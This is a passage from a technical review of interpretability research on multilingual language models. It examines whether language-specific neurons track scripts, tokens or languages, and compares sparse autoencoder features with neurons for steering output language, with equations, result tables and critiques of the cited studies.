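In a second experiment, Verma and colleagues shuffled the words in each sentence but kept the script. The set of selected neurons changed much less. The similarity between the neuron sets for the original and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and Russian, and was about 0.6 overall in the larger models. Activation probabilities and entropies hardly changed.

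This rules out a strong dependence on syntax, but it isn't evidence that the neurons respond to scripts rather than languages. A person who reads German can recognize a shuffled German sentence as German, and a neuron that responds to the language itself should also respond to that sentence. The high figures for Chinese, Japanese and Thai need a further check because these languages don't put spaces between words. If the program split sentences at spaces before shuffling, it would have left most sentences in these languages almost intact. Korean and Russian do use spaces, so the overall result doesn't depend on how the program split the sentences.

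They then asked whether the neurons' activations reflect deeper properties of languages, such as their family, syntax or sound system. For each pair of a neuron and a property, they fitted a line to the data,

$$y_k \approx \beta x_k$$

with $x_k$ standing for the neuron's average activation in language $k$, and $y_k$ for the property's value in a database of the world's languages. They scored the fit on languages held out from the fitting. Language families were predictable from early layers, while sound systems became predictable mainly in the deepest ones.

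Neurons selected in both the native and the romanized run predicted these properties best, although the advantage was small for Gemma-2-2B's neurons. Whether a neuron survived shuffling made no such difference. With so few languages and so many properties, some good fits will occur by chance, so the comparison between groups is more informative than the scores themselves. Of the study's evidence, this comparison fits a purely surface-based account least well, because some neurons persist across scripts and these carry the most information about the languages.

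### Which neurons the output depends on

Verma and colleagues next compared the effects of changing these groups of neurons. They set the groups from the shuffling experiment to zero. For the groups from romanization, they replaced activations on Hindi text with the neurons' English averages, and activations on English text with their Hindi averages. The table gives perplexity after each change, divided by perplexity before it, on 100 sentences per language.

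| Neurons changed | Language | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive shuffling | English | 1.12 | 0.93 | 3.05 |
| Survive shuffling | Hindi | 2.79 | 4.35 | 1.11 |
| Original word order only | English | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Original word order only | Hindi | 1.08 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| Survive romanization | English | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Survive romanization | Hindi | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
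| Native script only | English | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
| Native script only | Hindi | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |

Verma and colleagues conclude that generation depends most on neurons that survive changes to the surface of the text. The shuffling results in Llama mostly support this conclusion, with the clearest effects in Hindi, but the romanization results conflict with it. In the Llama models, the neurons that survived romanization had little effect, while those tied to the native script had large effects. In an appendix, they write that representations not tied to script are not causally important, which contradicts the paper's main conclusion.

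The two results are consistent with each other if the neurons respond to tokens. Shuffling preserves the tokens, so the neurons that remain after it can be token detectors. Romanization replaces the tokens, so token detectors should drop out. In both experiments, the output depended most on the neurons that appear to follow tokens, which supports the surface view more strongly than the paper's own summary does.

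The perplexity results are questionable. In Gemma-2-2B, changing random neurons multiplied perplexity by anything from 0.15 to 3.15, so the effects of the selected neurons are hard to distinguish from noise. In Llama-3.2-1B, changing random neurons altered perplexity by no more than about 6%. But the ratios and absolute changes that Verma and colleagues report imply that the unmodified Llama model had a perplexity of about 2,350 on plain English sentences, where a working model should score in the tens.

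It is also unclear which text they measured perplexity on. They explain the fall to 0.31 by saying that the model abandoned Hindi and continued in fluent English. But a push towards English should raise the perplexity of a fixed Hindi sentence. The text the models wrote is therefore better evidence than the ratios.

### Traditional characters and words in two scripts

When Verma and colleagues zeroed the neurons that were still selected after shuffling, Llama-3.2-1B mixed scripts within single words. It wrote किरायedarों for the Hindi word for "tenants" (किरायेदारों, *kirāyedāroṁ*), replacing the middle of the word with Latin letters that spell roughly the right sounds. Gemma-2-2B produced 斯坦ford for Stanford and मलेria for malaria. Changing random neurons, or those no longer selected after shuffling, did not produce such words.

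The same thing happened in Tang and colleagues' Everest example, in which LLaMA-2 70B switched to Traditional characters after losing its Simplified Chinese neurons. The model first wrote the mountain's name entirely in Traditional characters. Later it wrote 珠my朗ma峰, where *ma* is the standard romanization of one missing character and *my* is close to *mu*, the romanization of the other. The normal answer describes the climber as excited and proud, and the altered one describes the climber as excited and gratified.

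For neurons selected on Simplified text, the surface view predicts a move to another set of characters for the same language. The half-Latin words suggest that the model still had the right word and lacked only the usual way to write it.

These examples have other explanations. *Stanford* and *malaria* are English spellings, so they could be ordinary slips into English, though किरायedarों could not. The model may also treat Simplified and Traditional Chinese as varieties from different places and sources, in which case a language signal could distinguish them too. The examples were also selected, and counting Simplified, Traditional and Latin characters over many answers would show how typical they are.

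### Romanized words inside the model

Models may represent a word in Latin letters before writing it in another script, even when they work correctly. Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *RomanLens* using the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at earlier layers to show roughly what the model would write if it stopped there. When Llama-2 7B translated the French *porte* ("door") into Hindi, fragments of *darwaza*, the romanized form of the answer, appeared between layers 20 and 29, before Devanagari letters replaced them.

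Saji and colleagues call this latent romanization. They searched the last ten layers of several models and counted it as present when a piece of the romanized word had a probability above 0.1. They found it in Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not in Chinese. They suggest that Chinese differs because its characters don't spell out sounds and because the models were trained on a lot of Chinese text.

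Latent romanization was uncommon, however. In most languages, it appeared in at most about 1% of cases at the first token of a word and at most about 20% at the last. The model has usually chosen the word by the last token, so romanization can't be a necessary step in choosing it. For tokens in the middle of a word, the researchers also counted any substring of the romanized form as a match, including single letters, so some matches may be accidental.

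Their second experiment is stronger evidence for shared processing. They inserted the model's internal vectors for a Hindi word, such as the word for "elephant", while it was translating a different word from Malayalam into Italian. At suitable layers, the model then tended to produce the Italian for "elephant". The probabilities were almost identical whether the Hindi word was in Devanagari or Latin letters. The KL divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero when they match, stayed below 0.01. The pattern also held for an average over several Indian languages.

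This seems to conflict with the weak translations from romanized Hindi in the table above, but Saji and colleagues used single common words and a romanization program designed for Indian languages, while Verma and colleagues used whole sentences and a general-purpose converter.

### Serbian in two alphabets

Serbian avoids most of the problems that romanized Hindi has, because its speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters and each alphabet converts almost perfectly into the other. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) ran 30 sentences, a paraphrase of each and 30 unrelated sentences through Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Karne compared which sparse features were active, again using Jaccard similarity.

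The same sentence in the two alphabets had a similarity of 0.58, slightly higher than the 0.54 for a sentence and its paraphrase in one script. Unrelated sentences scored 0.28, whether or not they shared a script. From the smallest model to the largest, similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.65 for the same sentence in the two alphabets and fell from 0.42 to 0.21 for unrelated sentences in different alphabets.

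These figures are compatible with the low overlap after romanization. Karne counted every active feature, most of which probably relate to meaning or grammar, while LAPE keeps only the units that distinguish languages best. Karne also read the features at the last token of each sentence. If that token is a full stop, it is the same in both alphabets, and features that respond to Cyrillic letters would mostly be inactive there.

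One comparison does suggest that some features respond to a language regardless of its alphabet. Unrelated Serbian sentences in different alphabets shared more features (0.28) than unrelated Serbian and English sentences did (0.19). Running LAPE on Serbian in both alphabets, with other languages in each for comparison, would test this directly on neurons.

### Different languages in one script

Script alone can't explain the neurons that LAPE finds for languages with the same alphabet. In LLaMA-2 70B, it finds thousands of neurons each for French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian, which all use Latin letters. Verma and colleagues report significant overlap between the neuron sets of languages that share a script, but the sets aren't identical. If the neurons that distinguish these languages respond to surface features, they must be responding to frequent tokens.

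That makes it harder to test, since the frequent tokens of French are much of what distinguishes French text from Spanish. Some neurons do look like token detectors. Arora and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of Llama 3.1 that perfectly separated Arabic prompts from the rest, and it was automatically described as activating after Arabic tokens. But the German neuron in Pythia must respond to more than the current token, because it also fires on tokens that German shares with English. The best tests would use French text made up of rare words, or the same digits and names in French and Spanish sentences.

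### How a model chooses a script

If script and language are separate inside a model, it should be possible to change one without the other. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, tried this in two Llama 3.1 and two Aya Expanse models. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged the residual stream over native-script sentences and over the same sentences in Latin letters, and took the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, as a direction $v_\ell$. They then added it at every layer while the model wrote:

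$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, a moderate strength of $\alpha$ = 0.25 usually switched the script to or from Latin letters. When asked in Devanagari how to manage time better, the model answered in Hindi written in Latin letters. A direction built from Hindi and Arabic alone also turned Russian, Greek and Thai output into Latin letters. The reverse direction, away from Latin letters, was less consistent. It sometimes pushed Polish towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic, so it seems to encode "not Latin" more than any particular script.

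They next looked for attention heads, the separate units of an attention block, that carry the choice. They copied one head's activation from a native-script run into a Latin-script run and measured the change in

$$m = \log \sum_{t \in V_{\mathrm{nat}}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in V_{\mathrm{lat}}} e^{z_t}$$

where $z_t$ is the score of token $t$, and the two sums cover the tokens that begin with native and with Latin letters. Five of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 heads, all in the later layers, stood out. Copying their activations at every step made the model switch from Latin letters to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Copying them only at the first token worked on 36%, so the heads keep acting throughout the text, and the first word alone often doesn't settle the script. In the opposite direction the figures were 77% and 4%.

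The heads found with Hindi and Arabic also worked in most other languages tested. With the ten strongest heads from Arabic, a Russian request for a poem produced a Russian poem in Latin letters. Silencing ten heads changed only 20% of native-script answers to Latin letters, so other parts of the model can make up for them. Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that Latin letters are the model's default and that other scripts depend on a small, shared mechanism.

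Their Marathi examples suggest that script and language are not fully separate. The Devanagari outputs are in Marathi, but the Latin ones appear to be in Hindi, both when the heads changed the script and when the model answered a romanized Marathi prompt without any intervention. In the second case, the prompt asked for a short story (*gosht* in Marathi), and the model offered a recipe, apparently because it treated the prompt as Hindi, in which *gosht* means "meat".

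### What the two sets of findings have in common

Most of this evidence is compatible with the low overlap that Verma and colleagues found, because they compared only the 1% of neurons that best distinguish languages. Saji and colleagues and Karne looked at whole internal states, which can share most of their content even if the most selective neurons differ. *The Latin Substrate* even supports separation by script in the later layers, where a simple classifier can tell a language's two scripts apart almost perfectly.

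Verma and colleagues also make the broader claim that models process different scripts through disjoint subspaces. A selection of 1% of the neurons can't establish that, and the nearly identical results from inserting Devanagari and romanized words count against it, at least for the meaning of common words.

### Why a script-bound neuron could still carry a language signal

If the neurons LAPE selects for Hindi respond only to Devanagari tokens, later layers could still use them to identify the text as Hindi by combining the script with a few tokens that don't occur in Marathi. Romanized Hindi could activate the same later signal through other neurons. LAPE would then select nearly disjoint sets of neurons for the two scripts, even though the model had one language signal for both. *The Latin Substrate* does not rule out a similar arrangement on the output side, where neurons might compute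 the signal that the script-choosing heads use.

The German neuron in Pythia has both roles, since it raises the scores of common German tokens and later layers depend on it.

When Verma and colleagues replaced the Hindi neurons' activations with English averages, Llama-3.2-1B often continued in English. This hints that script-bound neurons affect more than letters. If they controlled only the script, we would expect Hindi in Latin letters, as in *The Latin Substrate*. But the English averages may themselves have pushed the model towards English, and a model this small may rarely write romanized Hindi anyway.

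A sharper test would be to force the script-bound Hindi neurons on, use a neutral prompt and block every Devanagari token from the output. If the model wrote Hindi in Latin letters, the neurons would be passing on a language signal. If it wrote English, they would more likely be promoting Devanagari tokens. The model would have to be able to write romanized Hindi when asked, because otherwise English output would show only that it lacks this ability.

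## The case that sparse features represent language better than neurons

The previous two views disagree about what language-specific neurons do, but both treat the neuron as the right unit to study. On the third view, it is the wrong unit because so many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The signal for Korean text may lie along a direction in the model's activations that no single neuron matches. A method that scores neurons one at a time would find only neurons that partly align with this direction and also respond to other features.

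Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on Korean text, but also on academic citations, English dialogue and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to load web pages). A combination of neurons could pick out Korean more precisely, as a simpler, invented example shows. Suppose that Korean text activates neurons 1 and 2, citations activate only neuron 1, and HTTP requests activate only neuron 2, each time at a strength of 1. Neither neuron alone identifies Korean, but their activations add up to 2 on Korean text and to 1 on the others. A unit that adds the two activations, subtracts 1.5 and ignores negative results therefore responds only to Korean.

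A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for such combinations automatically. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained one on a single-layer transformer. According to Anthropic, which published the work, the SAE split the layer's 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including some for Hebrew text and Arabic script. Such features could still be responding to letters rather than languages, since Persian and Urdu also use Arabic letters.

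### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model into a much longer list of feature activations $f$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

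ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each row of $W_{enc}$ is a pattern to look for, for example "neuron 1 plus neuron 2", and the bias $b_{enc}$ sets a threshold, such as the 1.5 in the invented example. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction $d_i$ that feature $i$ adds to the rebuilt vector.

The SAEs in the studies below have between 16,384 and about 131,000 features per layer, for vectors of a few thousand numbers at most. With so much room, an SAE could rebuild $x$ perfectly and learn nothing of interest, so it also needs a rule that keeps most features at zero. The original rule adds a penalty to the training loss:

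$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

A TopK SAE keeps only the $K$ largest feature activations on each token, and a JumpReLU SAE discards every activation below a learned threshold. If only 32 features can be active on a token, each has to represent something that recurs often. The language of a text recurs on nearly every token, so it is a good candidate for a feature.

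Most work on language takes the vector $x$ from the residual stream. A single feature there can draw on hundreds of thousands of neurons and on attention heads, so it isn't simply a cleaner version of one neuron.

### Features that respond to one language

Deng and colleagues used public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 100 parallel sentences in each of ten languages through the models. If $\mu_s^L$ is the average activation of feature $s$ on language $L$, and $\gamma_s^L$ the mean of its averages over the other nine, their measure of how far the feature belongs to $L$ is

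$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

For most languages, one feature per layer scored far above the rest, and sometimes two did.

Because the measure is a difference and not a ratio, it can rank strong features above more specific ones. A feature that averages 20 on French and 15 elsewhere scores 5, while one that averages 4 on French and zero elsewhere scores 4. Something like this may happen in Gemma 2 2B, where the second-ranked French feature is also one of the top two Spanish features in six layers.

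To find out whether the features respond only to particular tokens, Deng and colleagues used GPT-4o to write sentences in one language, then replaced the final noun with its equivalent in another. After a Spanish sentence, French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish feature more than they did alone, and their own language's feature less. The changes were larger for French nouns than for Korean ones, and in deeper layers. Since the nouns themselves were the same, the features must also respond to the surrounding words. However, the test used only five sentences per language. Neuron 669 in Pythia also responds to context, so this isn't an advantage of features over neurons.

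Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, apply LAPE's entropy criterion to SAE features rather than neurons, in a method called SAE-LAPE. SAE features fire on far fewer tokens than neurons do, so the method replaces Tang and colleagues' threshold. A feature must be active on more than 10% of the tokens in a language and in at least 98% of the example texts, and its activation probability in every other language must be less than half as high. A feature that fires on 60% of French tokens and 25% of Spanish ones meets the last condition, but at 35% for Spanish it would count as shared.

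In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features passed, an average of 36 for each of 15 languages. EleutherAI had trained the SAEs on the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks, using multilingual text.

Andrylie and colleagues then had a language model describe what activates each feature, and tested the descriptions by having another model use them to predict where the feature would be active. The median accuracy was about 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some descriptions seem too narrow. Two Korean features are described as responding to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, but a feature has to be active in 98% of the Korean texts to qualify, and those texts can't all be about King Sejong. Andrylie and colleagues based the descriptions on the examples that activate each feature most strongly, and acknowledge that these can misrepresent the weaker ones.

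Some of the features respond to more than one language. A Turkish feature also responds to verb endings in Romance languages, and a Japanese one is strongly active on pieces of Bulgarian words. SAEs are meant to separate unrelated properties like these, which suggests that the separation is incomplete.

### Removing a language's features

Deng and colleagues tested whether the model uses the features by removing them from the residual stream. With $\hat{d}$ for the feature's direction scaled to length 1, the intervention is

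$$x' = x - \hat{d}\,\hat{d}^{\top}x$$

which deletes the part of $x$ that lies along that direction. Removing the top two features of a language at a single layer raised the loss on text in that language much more than on other text. In some layers, removing both French features did more damage to French than the two separate removals added together. That is what one would expect if each could partly stand in for the other. On Spanish and Japanese, the separate effects simply added up.

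This method removes slightly more than the intended feature. An SAE has many more features than $x$ has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and deleting one feature also removes part of any other that points in a similar direction. Deleting the French features also raised the Spanish loss in some layers, but the damage was otherwise confined to one language, which suggests that this overlap is small for most language features.

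Andrylie and colleagues compared features and neurons in the same model by pushing against either kind of unit at every layer. They scaled each unit's contribution by its maximum activation $z_j^{max}$ in the multilingual text:

$$x_{new} = x + \alpha\, z_j^{max}\, d_j$$

Suppressing a language's features at $\alpha = -0.2$ raised perplexity mainly in that language. At the same $\alpha$, suppressing the neurons that LAPE selected had a weaker effect that spread more to other languages. This is direct evidence that features are more selective. However, the same $\alpha$ may not make the two interventions equally strong, because features and neurons differ in number and in maximum activation.

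### Steering with one feature or a few

The most striking results come from changing a single feature. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, compared Gemma-2-9B's SAE activations on 1,000 English sentences and their translations, and picked the three features at each layer that differed most. Then, as the model responded to 500 English prompts, they raised one of these features at one layer by its average difference between the two languages. The table gives the share of outputs in the target language and a LaBSE score, which measures how similar the output is in meaning to the English prompt (1 is identical). Outputs in the wrong language score zero.

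| Target language | Right language, one feature | Right language, prompt | LaBSE, one feature | LaBSE, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% | 35.6% | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Japanese | 93.8% | 59.8% | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Spanish | 88.8% | 78.6% | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| French | 85.2% | 62.6% | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The steering figures are for the best of the three candidate features, which favours steering somewhat. The prompt figures come from an instruction-tuned version of the model that was asked to write in the target language.

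Chou and colleagues conclude that steering preserves meaning, since two unsteered English outputs from the same prompt have a similarity of 0.46. But that figure compares two outputs, while the scores in the table compare an output with its prompt. If the scores and success rates come from the same outputs, dividing each score by the success rate gives a rough similarity for outputs in the right language, which is 0.46 to 0.52 for steering and 0.74 to 0.78 for prompting. Part of that gap may exist because the instruction-tuned model sometimes translated the prompt instead of answering it. Still, one printed example suggests that steering can damage content. Asked to complete "Artificial intelligence is important because", the steered model wrote in fluent Spanish that artificial intelligence is the intelligence human beings have.

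Counting units is a misleading way to compare changing one feature with fixing the values of Kojima and colleagues' 2,000 neurons, because a residual-stream feature adds a full vector of 3,584 numbers to a stream that every later layer reads. A difference-of-means vector, which involves no SAE, also counts as one direction. The feature may still help show where the signal comes from. At layer 29, a single attention head contributed most to the features of all four languages when the text was in the matching language. Methods that search only feed-forward neurons would miss that contribution, though Chou and colleagues caution that their analysis is correlational.

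Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, find features without comparing languages at all. They take 100 sentences in the target language and, for each, a sequence of random vocabulary tokens of about the same length. If $\rho_j$ is the share of texts in which feature $j$ is active at least once, the selected set is

$$S = \{j : \rho_j^{lang} \geq \tau\} \setminus \{j : \rho_j^{rand} \geq \tau\}$$

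Setting $\tau$ = 1 keeps features that are active in every sentence and drops those that are also active in every random sequence, such as features for punctuation or spaces. This removes nearly all the candidates, and in Llama 3.1 8B, fewer than five usually remain per language at a layer. Removing the top two for a language raises the loss almost only on that language.

The random sequences also help with the script problem. They contain many Latin letters, so a feature for the Latin alphabet should be active in all of them and be filtered out. A feature for Chinese characters could survive, because some sequences may contain none. A feature that Spanish and Portuguese share could also survive, because the method doesn't compare one language with another. Wong and colleagues checked for selectivity on English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese, no two of which are as close as Spanish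 and Portuguese.

They steered the model by summing the selected features' directions, each multiplied by its average activation, and adding the result to the residual stream. They used Kojima and colleagues' task, which asks the model to translate an English sentence into an unnamed language, with 12 target languages. The score is the share of outputs in the right language multiplied by their BLEU score, so 80% success with a BLEU of 25 would give 20.

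| Model | Language named in prompt | Difference of means | All SAE features | LangFIR's features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.2 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 15.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.5 | 23.9 | 23.2 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7 | 22.2 | 4.7 | 23.4 |

A few features therefore do as well as the difference-of-means vector or slightly better, and even one feature gives most of the result in Llama. They also need much less data, since ten sentences in the target language were enough for similar scores, whereas the difference-of-means method in this test used parallel sentences in several languages. Naming the language in the prompt worked best in this test. But when the model had to answer a question about an English passage, prompting averaged 10.8 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 19.4 for LangFIR and 18.9 for the difference of means. The prompted model almost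 always answered in English when given the long English passage.

Deng and colleagues also use features to decide when to steer. They add a difference-of-means vector only on tokens where the top two features of the source language are active. Compared with adding the vector without this condition, the average share of texts that continued in another language, over nine source languages, rose from 84% to 90% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 84% to 88% in Gemma 2 9B, and stayed at about 89% in Gemma 2 2B. The conditional method steered three layers and the unconditional one only a single layer, because the unconditional method worked worse on several. The conditional method also did less damage to text in other languages, which is nearly guaranteed because the source-language features are mostly inactive there. These results show that features are good at detecting the source language, but the vector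 that changes the language still comes from the residual stream.

### Direct comparisons with neurons

Most of these studies don't test neurons. Two of them put features and LAPE-selected neurons through the same tests:

| Study | Test | Model | Features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrylie and colleagues | Limiting damage to one language | Llama 3.2 1B | better | worse |
| Andrylie and colleagues | Identifying the language of a text | Llama 3.2 1B | slightly below fastText | poor |
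| Andrylie and colleagues | Identifying the language of a text | Gemma 2 | comparable to fastText overall | comparable to fastText overall |
| *CLaS-Bench* (2026) | Steering answers into 32 languages | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 42.3 | 80.1 |

For the identification test, Andrylie and colleagues counted how often each language's features were active on a text and chose the language with the highest count. Counting suits features better than neurons because a feature's activation is usually exactly zero, so any activity is informative, while a neuron's gate value can rise slightly above zero on all kinds of text. A classifier that used activation strength might have done much better with neurons, since neuron 669 alone could separate German from English. Andrylie and colleagues point out that counting also favours languages with more features.

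*CLaS-Bench* is a benchmark for steering, with 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the target language and the answers' relevance to the question, which another model judges. An intervention that always produced the right language but irrelevant text would score zero. Difference-of-means vectors had the highest average, 84.5, followed by LAPE neurons at 80.1, and instructions in the prompt reached about 68. SAE features averaged 42.3 and scored lower than neurons in all 32 languages, including Vietnamese, where they scored 11 and neurons scored 95.

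The neuron method had an advantage because it could act on every layer, while public SAEs existed for only five of the model's layers. It could also switch off the neurons of other languages. But the SAE method in *CLaS-Bench* probably scored low mainly because it did not select language-specific features.

### Steering with the whole sparse vector

That method subtracts the source language's average from the target language's average for every feature in the SAE. It adds the whole difference $\Delta$ to the features of the current token, decodes the result and adds back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Because the decoder is linear, nearly everything cancels, and the new residual vector is

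$$h' = h + \alpha\, \frac{W_{dec}\,\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

If $\bar{h}$ is the average residual vector of a language and $\bar{e}$ the average reconstruction error, the direction of this push is

$$W_{dec}\,\Delta = (\bar{h}_{target} - \bar{h}_{source}) - (\bar{e}_{target} - \bar{e}_{source})$$

The first bracket is the ordinary difference-of-means vector. With a perfect SAE, the second bracket would be zero and both methods would push in the same direction. The SAE can improve on the simple vector only if the part it fails to reconstruct was unhelpful, and steering gets worse if that part contained information about the language. *CLaS-Bench* also suggests reconstruction error as a cause, along with gaps in the SAEs' training data. The score of 42.3 therefore mostly measures what this SAE loses at five layers, and gives little evidence about its best language features.

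Wong and colleagues' results support this reading. Moving every feature in the Llama SAE scored 4.7, while moving a few selected features from an SAE in the same public collection scored 23.4. The collection evidently has good features for language, but they work less well when the rest of the vector is moved too. In the two Gemma models, whose SAEs seem to reconstruct language better, moving every feature worked almost as well as the difference of means.

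None of these steering tests compared selected features with neurons under equal conditions. LangFIR's features would probably score well above 42 on *CLaS-Bench*, since they slightly outperformed the difference of means on translation. But neurons scored 80 on that benchmark and the difference of means only 84.5, so there is little room for improvement in widely used languages. Features seem more likely to have a large advantage over neurons in selectivity than in success at switching language.

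### SAEs trained mostly on English

Most public SAEs were trained mainly on English text. An SAE has a limited number of features and uses them for patterns that recur in its training data, so it might miss patterns in other languages. The mixed results with Gemma 2 in the identification test fit this concern, because the Gemma 2 SAEs were trained mainly on English, while the SAE for Llama 3.2 1B was trained on a multilingual corpus.

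*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) tests the concern. The researchers trained two sets of SAEs with identical settings, one on Wikipedia in 21 languages and one on English Wikipedia. They asked the models in one language to translate an English sentence, and used the whole sparse vector to steer the output into another language. The table gives results for the layer with the best COMET score, a measure of how well a translation preserves meaning (higher is better). SpBLEU is a version of BLEU that works across scripts.

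| Model and layer | SAE | Right language | SpBLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 14 | 21 languages | 54.4% | 24.8 | 73.6 |
| | English only | 52.2% | 24.9 | 73.2 |
| | Public | 45.0% | 15.7 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 21 languages | 57.0% | 22.5 | 73.3 |
| | English only | 60.9% | 21.0 | 71.6 |
| | Public | 0.1% | 0.0 | 2.7 |

The paper concludes that multilingual training consistently improves steering, but the gains over the English-only SAEs are small, and in Llama the English-only SAEs produced the right language more often. The gap between the public SAEs and both new sets is much larger, so it must come mainly from something other than the language of the training text. The researchers also selected 2.1 billion tokens for each set but trained on only about 123 million (30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens), and longer training might change the comparison.

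An English-only SAE can succeed at this task without a feature for Hindi. Steering with the whole vector only requires some combination of features to add up to the Hindi direction, and thousands of features learned from English may well be able to do that. So the result doesn't show that English-only SAEs contain clean features for other languages. One could test this by applying SAE-LAPE or LangFIR to both sets and comparing the features each returns.

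The paper also proposes a way to choose the layer before any steering. At each layer, it computes a vector for every language (the average activation in that language minus the average over the others) and the correlations between these vectors. It then measures how far a single direction dominates,

$$f_\ell = \frac{\lambda_{max}}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

where the $\lambda$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. The researchers interpret $f_\ell$ as the amount of structure that the languages share and $1 - f_\ell$ as how separable they are, and they steer where the two are equal. This picked out layers 14 and 23 in Gemma and the region from 13 to 15 in Llama. The choice worked well in Llama, but in Gemma the output was in the right language 54% of the time at layer 14 and only 24% at layer 23.

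The interpretation of $f_\ell$ is also doubtful. With equal amounts of text per language, vectors defined this way sum to zero, so they can't all point in the same direction. A high value means the languages lie along one axis, with some at each end. If ten languages had one vector and ten others had its opposite, $f_\ell$ would be 1 and the supposed separability would be 0, even though the model separated the two groups perfectly.

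English is the language that features capture least well. LangFIR finds fewer features for it than for the other languages, and removing them from Llama 3.1 8B barely affects the loss on English text. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled with general concepts in these models. An SAE trained on a lot of English may also split it into narrower features. Andrylie and colleagues found one English feature for conversation and storytelling and another for formal writing. A feature that responded only to conversation would not be active in every English text.

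The DLN results for neurons suggest another explanation. Many neurons that distinguish English are active on everything except English. Because SAE features can't take negative values, a "not English" signal would have to appear as a feature that is active in all the other languages, and SAE-LAPE would discard it as shared. Andrylie and colleagues found features shared by 9 to 15 languages, but left a closer study of them to future work.

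## Whether a neuron that responds to a language is needed for it

A neuron can fire mostly on Hindi even if the model can read and write Hindi without it. Its firing pattern could look the same whether it signals the language, detects letters and frequent tokens, or also does unrelated work. Most of the accurate German detectors in Pythia had no noticeable effect when researchers deactivated them, so some later methods select neurons by what they contribute to the model's computation.

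### Scoring neurons by the change they make

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, remove one neuron at a time and measure how much the output of its layer changes. They count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, in attention as well as in feed-forward blocks. For a neuron $N$ in layer $i$ and a document $c$, the importance is

$$\mathrm{Imp}(N \mid c) = \lVert T_{i \setminus N}(h_i) - T_i(h_i) \rVert_2$$

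where $h_i$ is what enters the layer, $T_i$ is the layer's computation, and $T_{i \setminus N}$ is the same computation with the neuron's parameters at zero. A neuron counts as French if its importance reaches a threshold on every document in a French corpus.

Removing a neuron from a feed-forward block subtracts its output weight vector, scaled by its activation, from the block's output. For a single token, the neuron's importance is therefore the length of that weight vector times the size of the activation (in a gated block, the product of the neuron's two factors), so the score still partly measures activation. It also measures only the change at the neuron's own layer, and a large change there may not affect the prediction.

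The selected neurons made up about 0.13% of all neurons in Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. Deactivating them left the models almost unable to summarize texts in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. The average score for overlap with a reference summary fell from 26.6 to 0.4 in Vicuna and from 25.8 to 0.2 in Mistral, while deactivating the same number of random neurons changed it by 0.1.

The models clearly need these neurons, but they may need them for other languages too. The selection rule never compares languages, and this test had no English scores. In a later test, Zhao and colleagues excluded the neurons associated with English and deactivated only the remaining ones in the last layers. Summarization scores in the other languages then fell by just 1.1 points in Vicuna and 1.5 in Mistral. The earlier collapse may therefore have come largely from deactivating neurons that English also uses,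 or neurons in earlier layers. On a reading test, deactivating the selected neurons in Vicuna's middle layers lowered scores by about 16 points in English and 15 in the other languages. Deactivating those in the first layers lowered scores by 0.5 points in English and 7.9 in the others, so at least that part of the set was selective.

### CRANE

Le and Li (2026) make necessity part of the definition in *CRANE*, where a set of neurons is specific to a language if masking it harms the model's performance in that language more than in others. They find candidates with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output score and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the units that contributed to it, so that the total stays the same. Each neuron's share measures its contribution to the prediction, taking the later layers into account.

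Adding up a neuron's relevance over the tokens of a text gives one value $R$ per text. CRANE then ranks neurons by the kurtosis of these values in each language,

$$\mathrm{kurtosis}(R) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

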